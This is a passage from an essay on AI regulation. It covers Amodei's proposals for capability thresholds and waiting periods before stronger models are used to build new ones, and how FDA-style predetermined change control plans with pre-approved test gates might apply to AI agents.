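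Amodei wants American law to let authorities stop a developer from training or releasing a model whose abilities have crossed a set threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei heads Anthropic, which would be bound by these proposals, and they help explain why the company does not commit itself to equally strict limits while its competitors remain free of them.

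The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already enforces something close to written failure criteria, though only for medical devices. A company that makes AI diagnostic software can submit a predetermined change control plan when it seeks permission to sell the product. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release a planned change without applying again, provided the change passes its tests. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours might allow the company to release a retrained version only if it still finds at least 95 of 100 known tumours.

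This arrangement gives companies a reason to be precise, because a company that specifies its tests exactly avoids months of waiting for each update. SB 53 offers no comparable benefit. The FDA's method would be harder to apply to a general coding agent, which has no single task and no agreed set of right answers. But a regulator could use the same approach more narrowly, such as by letting a developer widen an agent's permissions without a new review if it had met a gate that the regulator approved beforehand.
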